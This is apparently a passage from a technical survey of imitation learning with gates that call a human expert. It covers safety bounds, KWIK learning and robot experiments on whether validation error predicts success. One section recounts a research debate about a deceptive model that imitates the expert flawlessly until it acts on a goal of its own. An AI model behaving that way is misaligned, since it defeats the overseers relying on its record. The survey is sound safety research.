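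An engineer who tested the learner and the gate on dry roads would predict an unguarded error on 18% of drives. That is correct for dry roads, but the snowy drive has 360 unguarded errors, more than one every three steps. Pooling all the drives doesn't help much. The formula would then predict an unguarded error on 98% of drives, when the true figure is about 19%, because it uses an average and nearly all the missed queries fall on one drive. Compounding error makes the clustering worse, since each unguarded error can take the car somewhere less familiar, where both $p$ and $m$ are higher.

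### Missed queries against false alarms

Because errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct calls. Suppose the gate catches 95% of errors and has a false positive rate of 5%. In a 1,000-step drive with about 10 errors, it makes about 10 correct calls and 50 unnecessary ones.

Whether that is too many depends on how the harm of a failure compares with the burden of a call. On a common scale, let $F$ be the burden of a call on the expert's time, $M$ the harm from an unguarded failure, and $q$ the probability that the learner is about to fail. If the expert always prevents the failure, a call is worthwhile when $qM > F$. If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a call, the gate should call whenever $q$ exceeds 0.1%, and most of its calls will be false alarms even when it works correctly. A score that understates the risk tenfold would delay the call until the real risk was 1%.

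This calculation assumes the expert takes over instantly. A distracted driver might need two seconds to look up and grab the wheel, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time. The gate therefore has to alert the driver two seconds before the error, when the scene may still look ordinary. A gate that detects danger only once the car is in it alerts the driver too late to help, even if its AUROC is excellent.

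Frequent handovers are a problem in themselves because they interrupt the expert. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a method by Hoque and colleagues that uses two thresholds. The expert takes over when the estimated error rises above the upper threshold and keeps control until it falls below the lower one. The expert acts for more steps in total but is interrupted less often.

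If nobody can take over in time, the learner might stop instead. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies this option for a learner that has only demonstrations and must then act where its actions have different effects, as a car's brakes do on ice. The learner must still recognise when to stop, and stopping helps only where it is safe.

### Confident errors go uncorrected

A missed query also deprives the learner of a correction. Plain DAgger corrects confident errors like any others, but SafeDAgger and similar methods ask for a label only when the score is high. If the learner is wrong and the score is low, it gets no label, so the next policy trains on the same data as before and will probably make the same error with the same confidence.

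*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) shows how such an error can last forever. Its agent learns the costs of roads by driving them rather than by copying an expert, but the mechanism is the same. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The agent doesn't know the true weights, which are 1, 2 and 0.

On its first trip, the agent takes the shortest route. Four of the route's five stretches have features (1, 1, 1) and cost 3 each, and the fifth has features (1, 0, 0) and costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these five observations perfectly, and the agent uses them to calculate a cost of 13 for this route and 14 for each of the two alternatives. One alternative actually costs 12, but the agent never tries it, and every further trip on the familiar route confirms its estimates.

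A more careful agent would check which costs its data determine. A stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2 under any weights that fit the data, because (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0). No combination of the observed stretches gives (0, 0, 1), so a stretch with those features could cost anything. The lower-cost route contains two such stretches, and an agent that treats their costs as unknown tries the route on its second trip.

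Random spot checks are a cruder remedy. If the expert labels 1% of steps regardless of the uncertainty score, an error that recurs 300 times has only a 5% chance of never being checked. The first few occurrences will probably go unchecked, though, and one may be enough to wreck the car.

### Knowing what one knows

Li and colleagues turned the careful agent's distinction into a formal requirement called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". The learner knows a set $H$ of candidate functions, one of which is correct. At each step it receives an input and either gives an answer or replies "I don't know", and only after "I don't know" does it see the correct output, possibly with noise. It has to meet two conditions:

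- With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every answer it gives in the whole run is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one.
- The number of "I don't know" replies never exceeds a limit $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$, however long the run is.

If "I don't know" means calling the expert, a fully reliable gate would have to meet this standard. It must almost never fail to call the expert when it should, and it can't call the expert every time. These conditions must hold for inputs in any order, even if an adversary picks them, so they cover distribution shift. Guarantees for ordinary supervised learning assume that new inputs resemble the training inputs, and conformal thresholds rest on a similar assumption about new runs.

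When $H$ is finite and the labels have no noise, a simple algorithm meets the standard. It keeps every candidate that fits the labels so far and answers only if all of them agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and receives a label that eliminates at least one candidate, so it says this at most $|H| - 1$ times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with a group of regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever a certain peacemaker is absent. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each possible group could say it 1,024 times.

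An ensemble gate also acts only when several policies agree, but it doesn't have the algorithm's guarantee, because that guarantee comes from checking all the candidates and an ensemble contains only a few.

Meeting the standard can take a very large number of labels. Suppose an action is safe only if certain conditions out of a list of $n$ all hold, and the learner doesn't know which ones matter. If it is allowed to make mistakes, it can answer "unsafe" when in doubt and learn the rule with at most $n + 1$ errors. Under KWIK it may need a number of labels that grows like $2^{n/2}$, or about a million for 40 conditions. Noise also increases the number of labels needed. Estimating how often the expert passes one traffic island on the left, to within 5 percentage points and with 99% confidence, takes about 1,060 labels by the formula in the paper.

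Li and colleagues left open what property of a set of candidates determines the number of labels. *Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning* (Hanneke, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a closely related problem, in which a learner must act optimally and can query an expert. It found that the best possible guarantees depend on the *eluder dimension* of the set of policies. Roughly, this is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which the expert's earlier answers never determine the next one.

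### A learner that underestimates its own probabilities

Eliminating candidates one by one doesn't work when the expert's choices vary, because a single surprising action no longer proves a candidate wrong. Cohen and colleagues therefore replace elimination with Bayesian inference. Their learner starts with a finite or countable set of models of the expert and gives each a prior weight. At each step it does the following:

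1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the expert chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the top ones. A model stays if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action $a$, it finds the lowest probability that any top model assigns to $a$, and takes the action itself with that probability.
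4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability $\theta$, it calls the expert:

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi' \in \text{top models}} \pi'(a)$$

Suppose two models remain for the traffic island.

| | Pass left | Pass right | Call the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If both models gave left and right a probability of one half each, the learner would pick a side at random and never call, because the models would agree about how unpredictable the expert's choice was. If one model were certain of left and the other certain of right, the learner would always call. The rule therefore responds to epistemic uncertainty and ignores aleatoric uncertainty, which is what a gate should do.

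If model 2 is the true one, the car passes on the left with probability $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.78$, counting the expert's turns. This is 1.3 times the expert's 0.6. In general, as long as the true model is among the top ones, no action becomes more than $1 + \theta$ times as likely as it would be with the expert in control, so an action the expert would never take keeps a probability of zero. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proposes the principle "Don’t do anything I mightn’t do" for reinforcement learning, which fits this rule well.

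Cohen and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which the expert recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. The learner considered about half a million models. At one point, the true probability of a certain recommendation was 0.22 and the top models' estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, so the learner used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner called the expert an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. These were ideal conditions, because the set of models always included the true expert.

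### What the imitator's guarantee amounts to

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model and $|A|$ the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the top ones forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, and that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The sum of the cubes can be finite only if calls become rarer over time, although they may never stop. This limit on calls also keeps the learner safe. A single step can make a bad outcome at most $1 + \theta$ times as likely, but these factors multiply over a long run, so $\theta$ has to shrink.

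The main theorem concerns any bad event $B$ within the first $t$ steps. Let $P$ be its probability if the expert acted the whole time. The probability that $B$ happens under the learner while the true model has stayed among the top ones is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log \dfrac{t^2 s}{27P} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3P^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

As $P$ approaches zero, so does the bound, and an event that would never happen under the expert gets a bound of exactly zero. But the bound falls extremely slowly, as a power of the logarithm of $P$. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.01 for the true model, and $\alpha = 0.0001$, which keeps the true model under consideration with 99% probability, $s$ is about $5 \times 10^{15}$. For a 1,000-step drive, the bound is then below 1 only if $P$ is smaller than about $10^{-7{,}000{,}000}$. The limit on calls is just as loose. At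 ten steps a second, the learner could call at every step for about 15 million years without exceeding it.

These are worst-case figures, and the restaurant simulation did far better. The theorem therefore shows that safe imitation is possible in principle, but engineers can't use it to determine how safe a particular car is. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether the dependence on $\alpha$ can be improved.

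The proof also needs several assumptions. The set of models has to contain the expert's true policy, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many real settings. The designer has to choose $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$. The theorem on bad events also assumes that neither the world nor the expert reacts differently depending on who chose an action. Finally, the expert has to choose the action in the same step as the call, with no takeover delay. In return, the theorem covers worlds that never reset, whereas earlier theory on imitation assumed repeated episodes, where a crashed car, for example, is replaced with a new one.

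### The debate over practical approximations

No robot can run Bayesian inference over every plausible model of a human driver. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post by the paper's first author (michaelcohen, 2021), announced the result on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Researchers then argued about whether the guarantee would hold for an approximation. The post presented the method as a defence against a model that imitates the expert perfectly until a different action serves a goal of its own. Such a model is an extreme case of confident error, because its record up to that moment is flawless.

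Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that the result assumed the problem away. He withdrew this objection after Rohin Shah pointed out that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, not the trained model. He still thought most of the danger lay in how real training differs from Bayesian inference. Training a neural network yields something like the single most probable model, but the proof needs all of the most probable models. Vanessa Kosoy suggested that training many networks from random starting points might approximate them. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike.

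In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vlad Mikulik questioned whether the proof carries over to an ensemble of networks. The proof works because at least one top model, the true one, doesn't share the others' errors, but the networks in an ensemble could all have the same oddities. Mikulik still considered an ensemble safer than a single network. Cohen agreed that the networks' errors might be correlated and limited the claim to idealized Bayesian reasoning. That concession seems right, given how far the eight-network ensemble of Johnson and colleagues underestimated its error even on familiar kinds of image.

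Paul Christiano asked how many calls the method would need. If a great many wrong models each differ from the expert at only one step, and that step is different for each model, then each call eliminates only one of them, so the number of calls grows in proportion to $1/w$. Cohen considered this case unrealistic because most wrong models would fail early and in large groups. Christiano answered that this doesn't help against models competent enough to err very rarely.

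Kosoy then sketched a rule that needs fewer calls to the expert, for the case where the expert has two options and always chooses the same one in the same situation. Suppose the dangerous models have a total prior weight of at most $\epsilon$. The learner acts if the models that predict one option outweigh the rest by more than $\epsilon$, or if all remaining models predict the same option. Otherwise it calls the expert. If the true model has a weight of at least $\delta$, the learner makes on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon) + \epsilon/\delta$ calls. Christiano accepted the argument for this case but thought that $\epsilon/\delta$ might well be $2^{100}$ or more.

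Setting $\alpha$ too high can also make the learner unsafe. Koen Holtman imagined $10^{10}$ models with equal weight, all of which predict the expert correctly until every model except the true one predicts the same disastrous action. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the learner keeps only $10^4$ models, so it has almost certainly dropped the true one and takes the disastrous action because the remaining models agree on it. With $\alpha = 10^{-11}$, it keeps them all and calls the expert because the true model disagrees with the rest. This fits the theorem, which requires $\alpha$ to be smaller than $w$. But the limit on calls grows with $1/\alpha^3$, so a safer $\alpha$ allows many more calls.

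Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, have since disputed six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause extinction, including one about deceptive models. If they are right, the scenario behind much of the forum debate is less worrying, but Mikulik's objection still applies, because networks can share an error without any of them having a goal.

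### When asking for help is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian inference because it is often too hard to compute. They study irreparable errors, which they call catastrophes. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe through all $T$ steps is the product $\mu_1 \mu_2 \cdots \mu_T$. This is exact even when the steps depend on each other, because each factor takes the past into account.

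The learner should end up nearly as safe as the expert while calling less and less often. Formally, the gap between the expert's and the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe should go to zero as $T$ grows, and so should the share of steps with a call. The learner never observes $\mu_t$. It learns only from the expert's actions, and it can transfer them to similar situations under an assumption called *local generalization*:

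$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi_{\text{expert}}(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi_{\text{expert}}(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

In words, if the learner is in situation $x$ and copies what the expert did in $x'$, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that safety cannot be guaranteed in general. If the share of steps on which the learner calls the expert goes to zero, then in the worst case the gap in safety goes to 1, meaning that the expert is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the learner knows $L$ and all future inputs.

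The proof builds a world out of many small risks. Let the input be one random number between 0 and 1, and cut that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the safe action in one section tells the learner nothing about the next. The wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe (taking $L = 1$), and half that on average. Now let the learner take a million steps with 1,000 calls. At least 9,000 sections never receive a call, so the learner has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, on roughly 450,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

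$$e^{-450{,}000 \,\times\, 0.000025} = e^{-11.25} \approx 0.00001$$

Each wrong action looked almost harmless, and the damage came from repeating such errors hundreds of thousands of times.

The construction works because the expert's policy can be arbitrarily irregular. Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result for policy classes simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*. With two actions, it is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of choices. The class of rules "brake if the gap ahead is below some value" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for a large gap but not for a smaller one. In the impossible world, the dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

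A finite VC dimension is enough for the proof if the inputs are partly random, so that an adversary can't concentrate them on a few chosen points. If the adversary can pick every input exactly, the proof requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that even simple threshold rules fail to meet.

The algorithm has two parts:

- **Learning the policy.** The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy and calls the expert at random with a small probability. After each of these spot checks, it reduces the weights of the policies that disagreed with the expert.
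- **Checking for familiarity.** The learner picks a policy according to the weights and looks at the proposed action. It then searches for the nearest recorded situation in which the expert took that same action. If even the nearest one is too far away, it calls the expert.

The spot checks limit how often the learner errs, and the familiarity check limits how much harm each error can do. The product of the two limits goes to zero as $T$ grows. This is a looser standard than KWIK, since it allows errors that do little harm.

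*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to performing the task well. It compares the learner's performance on its own path with the expert's performance on the path the expert would have taken. A learner that drives into a ditch is therefore compared with an expert still on the road, even if no one could do better from inside the ditch. The paper proves that the learner's average shortfall per step goes to zero, without resets or prior knowledge of the environment.

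Their limit on the number of calls grows with $T$ raised to the power $\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}$, where $n$ is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, the limit for a million steps is calls on 3% of steps with one measurement, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. A camera image has many thousands of measurements. The learner needs so many calls because it starts with no data and has to cover the whole space of situations with them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues expect that a set of initial demonstrations would reduce the number considerably, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

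Both papers on catastrophe also assume that the learner can correctly measure the distance between situations. An assumption of this kind is necessary because, without local generalization, the task is impossible even for policy classes with finite VC dimension. Pixel distance is inadequate, since two images of a road can differ only by a few dark pixels that are a pedestrian. The 2025 paper compares the assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains an open problem. If a real detector places a snowy road close to a dry one, the learner won't call the expert, and the theorem does not limit what happens next.

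## Robot tests of whether training and held-out error predict success

Engineers often judge a robot policy by its error on recorded demonstrations because every test on a physical robot takes minutes of someone's time. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured how well that error predicts success on an SO-101, a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball lying near two red ones and drop it in a basket.

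One operator recorded 225 demonstrations by remote control. Cowling kept 25 out of training and drew training sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 from the rest, with each larger set including the smaller ones. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on these demonstrations. Two of them, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned from these demonstrations alone. ACT is a network that outputs a sequence of upcoming joint positions, and Diffusion Policy generates such a sequence by removing noise. The other two, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, had prior training on data from other robots. They are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions.

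Cowling trained most policies several times on the same demonstrations with different random seeds. In all, 82 *checkpoints* (saved copies of a trained policy) made 930 attempts at the task, starting from ten fixed arrangements of the balls. The attempts come from a companion study, Cowling's *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which describes the failures in more detail.

### Loss and action error

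A policy's *loss* is the quantity that its training minimises. Its *action error* is the difference between its actions and the expert's. The two are nearly the same for ACT but not for the other three policies. Training for those three adds a random amount of noise to a demonstrated action sequence, and the network learns to predict either the noise or, in flow matching, the direction back to the clean sequence. The loss is the error of that prediction, averaged over all noise levels. In use, the network starts from pure noise and corrects it many times in a row, and only the final result reaches the arm.

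To put all the policies on one scale, Cowling ran each of them on the held-out recordings and computed

$$\text{action error} = \frac{1}{NHJ}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left|\hat{a}_{n,h,j} - a_{n,h,j}\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of video frames, $H$ the number of steps the robot would carry out before the policy looks again, and $J$ the number of joints, which is six.

Held-out loss can rise while held-out action error falls. As Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA trained, their held-out loss rose to between 2.0 and 5.3 times its first recorded value, while their held-out action error stayed about level with small training sets and fell by up to 29% with large ones. Cowling's explanation is that these networks come close to memorising the training actions and pull any noisy sequence towards them. On a held-out frame, the correct action is not among the memorised ones, so many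 of the individual corrections are wrong, but the full chain of corrections still ends at a similar action that suits the situation. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every one of these runs a tenth of the way through.

### What the errors predicted

Cowling compared errors with success using Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If an error measure is useful, its correlation with success should be close to −1.

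Models with higher loss on training demonstrations tended to succeed more often on the robot, the opposite of what one would expect. Cowling measured this loss on the 12 demonstrations that every training set contained, and its correlation with success was +0.86 for ACT, +0.67 for SmolVLA and +0.51 for $\pi_{0.5}$. The amount of training data explains this. ACT trained on only the 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly but succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts, while ACT trained on 100 fitted the same 12 less closely and succeeded in 37 of 40. This is a stark example of training error being optimistic, but it doesn't show that fitting the same training set more closely does harm.

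Held-out action error had the right sign, but it added nothing to a simple count of the demonstrations.

| Policy | Correlation of held-out error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among models trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, pauses removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
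| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The middle column shows the correlations Cowling simulated by assuming that success depended only on the size of the training set. They are close to the observed correlations because held-out error fell very consistently as the number of demonstrations rose (correlations of −0.95 to −0.99). None of the figures in the last column differs reliably from zero.

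That last column is weaker evidence than it looks. A policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 16 percentage points over ten attempts. When Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice, the results differed by an average of two successes in ten. That much noise could easily hide a modest link between error and success. SmolVLA provides firmer evidence. Four copies trained on the same 200 demonstrations started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, although their held-out errors differed by only about 1%.

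When different kinds of policy were compared at 200 demonstrations, the correlation between held-out error and success was +0.90 across the five rows of the table, so policies with lower error tended to succeed less often. Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings had the lowest held-out error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts across all training sets.

With five items, a random ordering gives a correlation at least as strong as +0.90, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Cowling also scored the models over different lengths: 100 steps for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, and 24 for Diffusion Policy. Predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, so ACT's error would be higher than Diffusion Policy's even if the two were equally accurate at each step. The correlation is therefore weak evidence for a general finding, but the 3 successes in 110 attempts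 still need an explanation.

### Arms that never start

In 106 of those 110 attempts, the arm never left its starting position. SmolVLA failed the same way in 94 of 200 attempts, while ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$ always moved the arm. The motors were working, and the policy was commanding the arm to stay still.

The demonstrations begin with a pause before the operator moves, typically 2.8 seconds long. At 30 frames a second, the arm is at rest and should keep still for about 84 frames, then starts to move in the next. The pause ends when the operator decides to begin, but no camera records that decision. A policy that keeps still whenever it sees the arm at rest is therefore right on about 99% of these recorded frames. On the robot, keeping still produces the same view again, so the policy keeps still again.

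Cowling compares this with the *inertia problem* in self-driving research. In recordings, a stopped car usually stays stopped the next moment, so a driving policy can learn to stay stopped even after the light turns green.

Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure because the person always moved eventually, so no recording shows an arm that has waited too long. The opening frames, in which the person has not yet moved, even lower the average error of a policy that never starts. An engineer who relied on that average would leave the policy in control, which wastes time when a robot arm is working at a table and could be dangerous when a car is at a junction.

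Removing the pauses from the training recordings largely fixed Diffusion Policy's failure to start. With the same training recipe, it failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts, down from 106 of 110, and succeeded in 49, up from 3. The held-out error got slightly worse, but the two errors aren't strictly comparable because the pauses were also removed from the held-out recordings. To check that the robot itself hadn't changed, Cowling retrained a policy on the original recordings and tested it alongside the others. That policy failed to start in 9 of 10 attempts.

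The pauses can't be the only cause, because ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$ learned from the same recordings and never froze. ACT carries out 100 steps at a time, or 3.3 seconds, so its action sequences usually extend past the pause. But the number of steps doesn't explain why SmolVLA froze and $\pi_{0.5}$ didn't, since both carry out 50 at a time. Lighting also mattered. The room was about half as bright in the main tests as in the recordings, and in brighter light five Diffusion Policy checkpoints started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2 of 50.

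Cowling suggests testing for this failure offline by giving each policy the opening frames of a demonstration and checking whether its output would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that the result correlates with how often the arm starts moving.

### Copying the previous action

A policy that takes recent history as input can get a low error by repeating the expert's last action. Suppose a car records the steering angle ten times a second while the expert alternates between holding the wheel straight for five seconds and holding it at 10 degrees for five seconds. A policy that copies the previous angle is wrong only when the angle changes, on 2 of every 100 steps, so its mean squared error is $2 \times 10^2 / 100 = 2$. A policy that steers based on the road and is off by 1.5 degrees at every step, sometimes left and sometimes right, has a higher error of 2.25.

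On the road, the second policy takes every bend with a slight wobble. The first starts with the wheel straight, copies its own last action, and so never turns. Its error was low only because the recordings gave it the expert's previous action at each step.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, found the same combination of lower error and worse control in simulated robot tasks. To generate training data, they wrote scripts that mimic features of human demonstrations, such as smooth motion that depends on earlier choices. Adding a short history to the policy's input lowered both the loss and the action error, yet success could fall. Overfitting can't explain this, because the scripts supplied new data throughout training. Park and Levine consider two explanations but don't settle which is right. One is action copying, and the other is that a policy with more inputs has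 more ways to meet something unlike its training data.

Giving the learner a history of earlier steps sometimes helps. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared ordinary cloning with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. On a simulated task in which two arms pass a hammer, the recurrent network raised the success rate from 17% to 71%.

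### Where held-out error did predict success

Once SmolVLA's arm had started to move, held-out action error correlated strongly with success (−0.81), but it correlated only weakly with how often the arm started (−0.18). Cowling scored both SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ over 50 steps, so their errors can be compared fairly. At 200 demonstrations, the two had almost equal held-out errors (4.98 and 5.11) and almost equal success rates once the arm had started (71% and 73%). Across all attempts, SmolVLA succeeded in only 38%, and nearly all of its gap with $\pi_{0.5}$ came from attempts in which the arm never moved.

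The amount of data may explain much of the −0.81 correlation, since SmolVLA's success after starting also rose with more demonstrations, from 11% with 12 to 71% with 200. Still, the correlation suggests that held-out error reflects some of the skills a task needs, but not failures that are absent from the recordings. Cowling recommends using held-out error to decide when to stop training and to catch faulty training runs, but advises against using it to choose between policies.

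Distance to the training data could also serve as a gate's score, but it gave a weaker signal. Cowling located the balls in the camera images and measured the distance from each test position to the nearest training position. With 12 demonstrations, success tended to be lower at greater distances (correlation −0.53 across the ten arrangements). With 200, every test position was within 11 millimetres of a training position, and the relation had disappeared (+0.15). Ten arrangements are too few to establish either correlation.

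The study used one arm and one task in one laboratory. The operator who recorded the demonstrations also scored the attempts and knew which policy was running, though a check against the recordings corrected only 27 of 1,340 scores. Each recipe used the same number of training steps for every training set, so training on 200 demonstrations used each frame about a seventeenth as often as training on 12. Only final checkpoints ran on the robot, so the study can't show whether success changes with held-out error during a single training run.

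### Choosing a checkpoint

In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues tested whether held-out loss identifies the best checkpoint with robomimic, a widely used set of simulated tasks and human demonstrations. At regular intervals during training, they ran each policy 50 times, then compared the checkpoint with the highest success rate to the one with the lowest held-out loss. The lowest-loss checkpoint's success rate was 10% to 100% lower in relative terms, where 100% means that it never succeeded. Choosing the last checkpoint instead reduced success by amounts in the same range.

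Some of that gap is luck. If a policy's true success rate were 50% at all 40 checkpoints, the best of the 40 tests would show about 65%, and any other choice of checkpoint would look about 23% worse. Noise could therefore produce the smaller drops in the range, but not the largest.

Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024), a community article, reports a similar experiment with 500 simulated attempts per checkpoint. For a diffusion policy that pushes a T-shaped block, held-out loss more than doubled between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps while success rose from 40% to about 63%. For an ACT policy that passes a cube between two arms, the loss changed by 2% while success rose from 53% to 62%.

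Park and Levine also found that success held steady or improved long after held-out loss began to rise. They suspect that an overfit policy drifts less because it follows the nearest demonstration more closely, but they leave a direct test to later work.

Results for action error are more favourable. In *CogWAM* (2026), action error tracked a physical robot's performance across checkpoints but not across tasks, where the same policy succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts at placing objects and 5 of 20 at sorting blocks. *WorldToken* (2026) reports that lower action error generally went with higher success over 50 simulated policies, but didn't reliably rank checkpoints that were close together. Action error can thus separate a barely trained policy from a well-trained one, but choosing among good ones usually requires tests on the robot.

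A much larger robot study, *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, found that held-out loss did not help predict success. Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 281 policies to grasp a network cable and plug it in with a five-fingered hand, and ran about 1,700 trials. Among 21 checkpoints of one kind of policy, the correlation between held-out loss and successful insertion was +0.08. Of 67 offline measures, only five passed the study's statistical checks, and all five described how short and smooth the predicted motion was (correlations of −0.70 to −0.80). These five predicted success only for that kind of policy and only for insertion.

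One of the 67 measures was the spread among eight actions sampled from the same policy, a common uncertainty score, and it didn't pass. But Abbas and colleagues averaged each measure over whole recordings, so their result doesn't rule out that the spread rises just before a policy fails.

### Errors that matter more than others

An average error over a whole recording gives every moment equal weight. When a gripper moves a bottle, its path through the air can vary by several centimetres without harm, but a small error at the grasp can make it drop the bottle. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores only the critical moments. An AI model that interprets video marks the parts of each demonstration that involve contact, precise alignment or visible risk. The method then averages overlapping predictions, as the robot would, and allows for small differences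 in timing.

Across 27 simulated VLA policies, the rank correlation with success was −0.61 for plain squared error and −0.87 with all the adjustments. Selecting the critical moments accounted for most of the improvement, giving −0.78 on its own. Among five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, plain error had a correlation of +0.90, meaning that policies with higher error tended to succeed more often, while the critical-moment score had −0.70. The result for plain error disagrees with Cowling, who found that held-out error fell steadily as data increased, and neither study explains the difference.

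On physical robots, Huang and colleagues compared four policies at a time, so a random ranking would be perfect once in 24 tries. The new score matched or beat plain error in seven of eight comparisons, but in one of those seven both had the wrong sign. Results were less consistent when different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations, because a policy can have a high error just because its style differs from the held-out demonstrations. The method would probably miss an arm that never starts moving, since leaving the rest position involves no contact, precision or obvious risk.

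Driving research had reached similar conclusions earlier. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to steer a simulated car and tested them in an unfamiliar town and weather. Among the half with the lowest steering error, the correlation between squared error and successful trips was only 0.39 in absolute value. Of two models with similar average error, one completed most trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Average error can miss such failures because a brief, large mistake in a bend hardly changes an average over hours of driving.

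Counting how often the predicted angle was off by more than a tenth of the expert's angle identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, while squared error did so in 6. Changing the recordings helped even more. Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, which resemble the view from a car that has turned off course, and the correlation for squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.77. Seven years later, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still described it as unclear whether offline tests reflect performance on the road.

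Recorded data can also make a fragile policy look robust. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), the diffusion policy that seemed least affected by faulty readings when tested on recorded data was the most fragile when it controlled the robot. The offline measure still predicted success well (a rank correlation of 0.93 over 16 policies), but this required knowing from earlier robot runs that the policies that looked robust were the poor ones.

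Park and Levine trained policies on the same information but scaled the inputs differently, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by ten. The policies had almost identical errors on training and held-out data, but their success differed widely. Park and Levine then measured error in the states each policy reached, by having the scripted expert make a fresh plan at each state and comparing its action with the policy's. This error tracked success better than held-out error did, but computing it required an expert that could respond in any state, which a script in a simulator can do much more easily than a person beside a robot.

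## Simulator experiments with error predictors and ensembles

In a simulator, a scripted expert can give an action in any state, and crashes do no harm. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers used a driving game and simple physics simulations to develop gates that predict the learner's error or measure how much several versions of the learner disagree. These experiments used small networks and short runs. Both ideas are still used, though later work has found weaknesses in the original methods.

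### SafeDAgger's error predictor

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger adds a second network that predicts whether the learner's steering differs from the expert's by more than a fixed limit. For an observation $o$, the correct answer is

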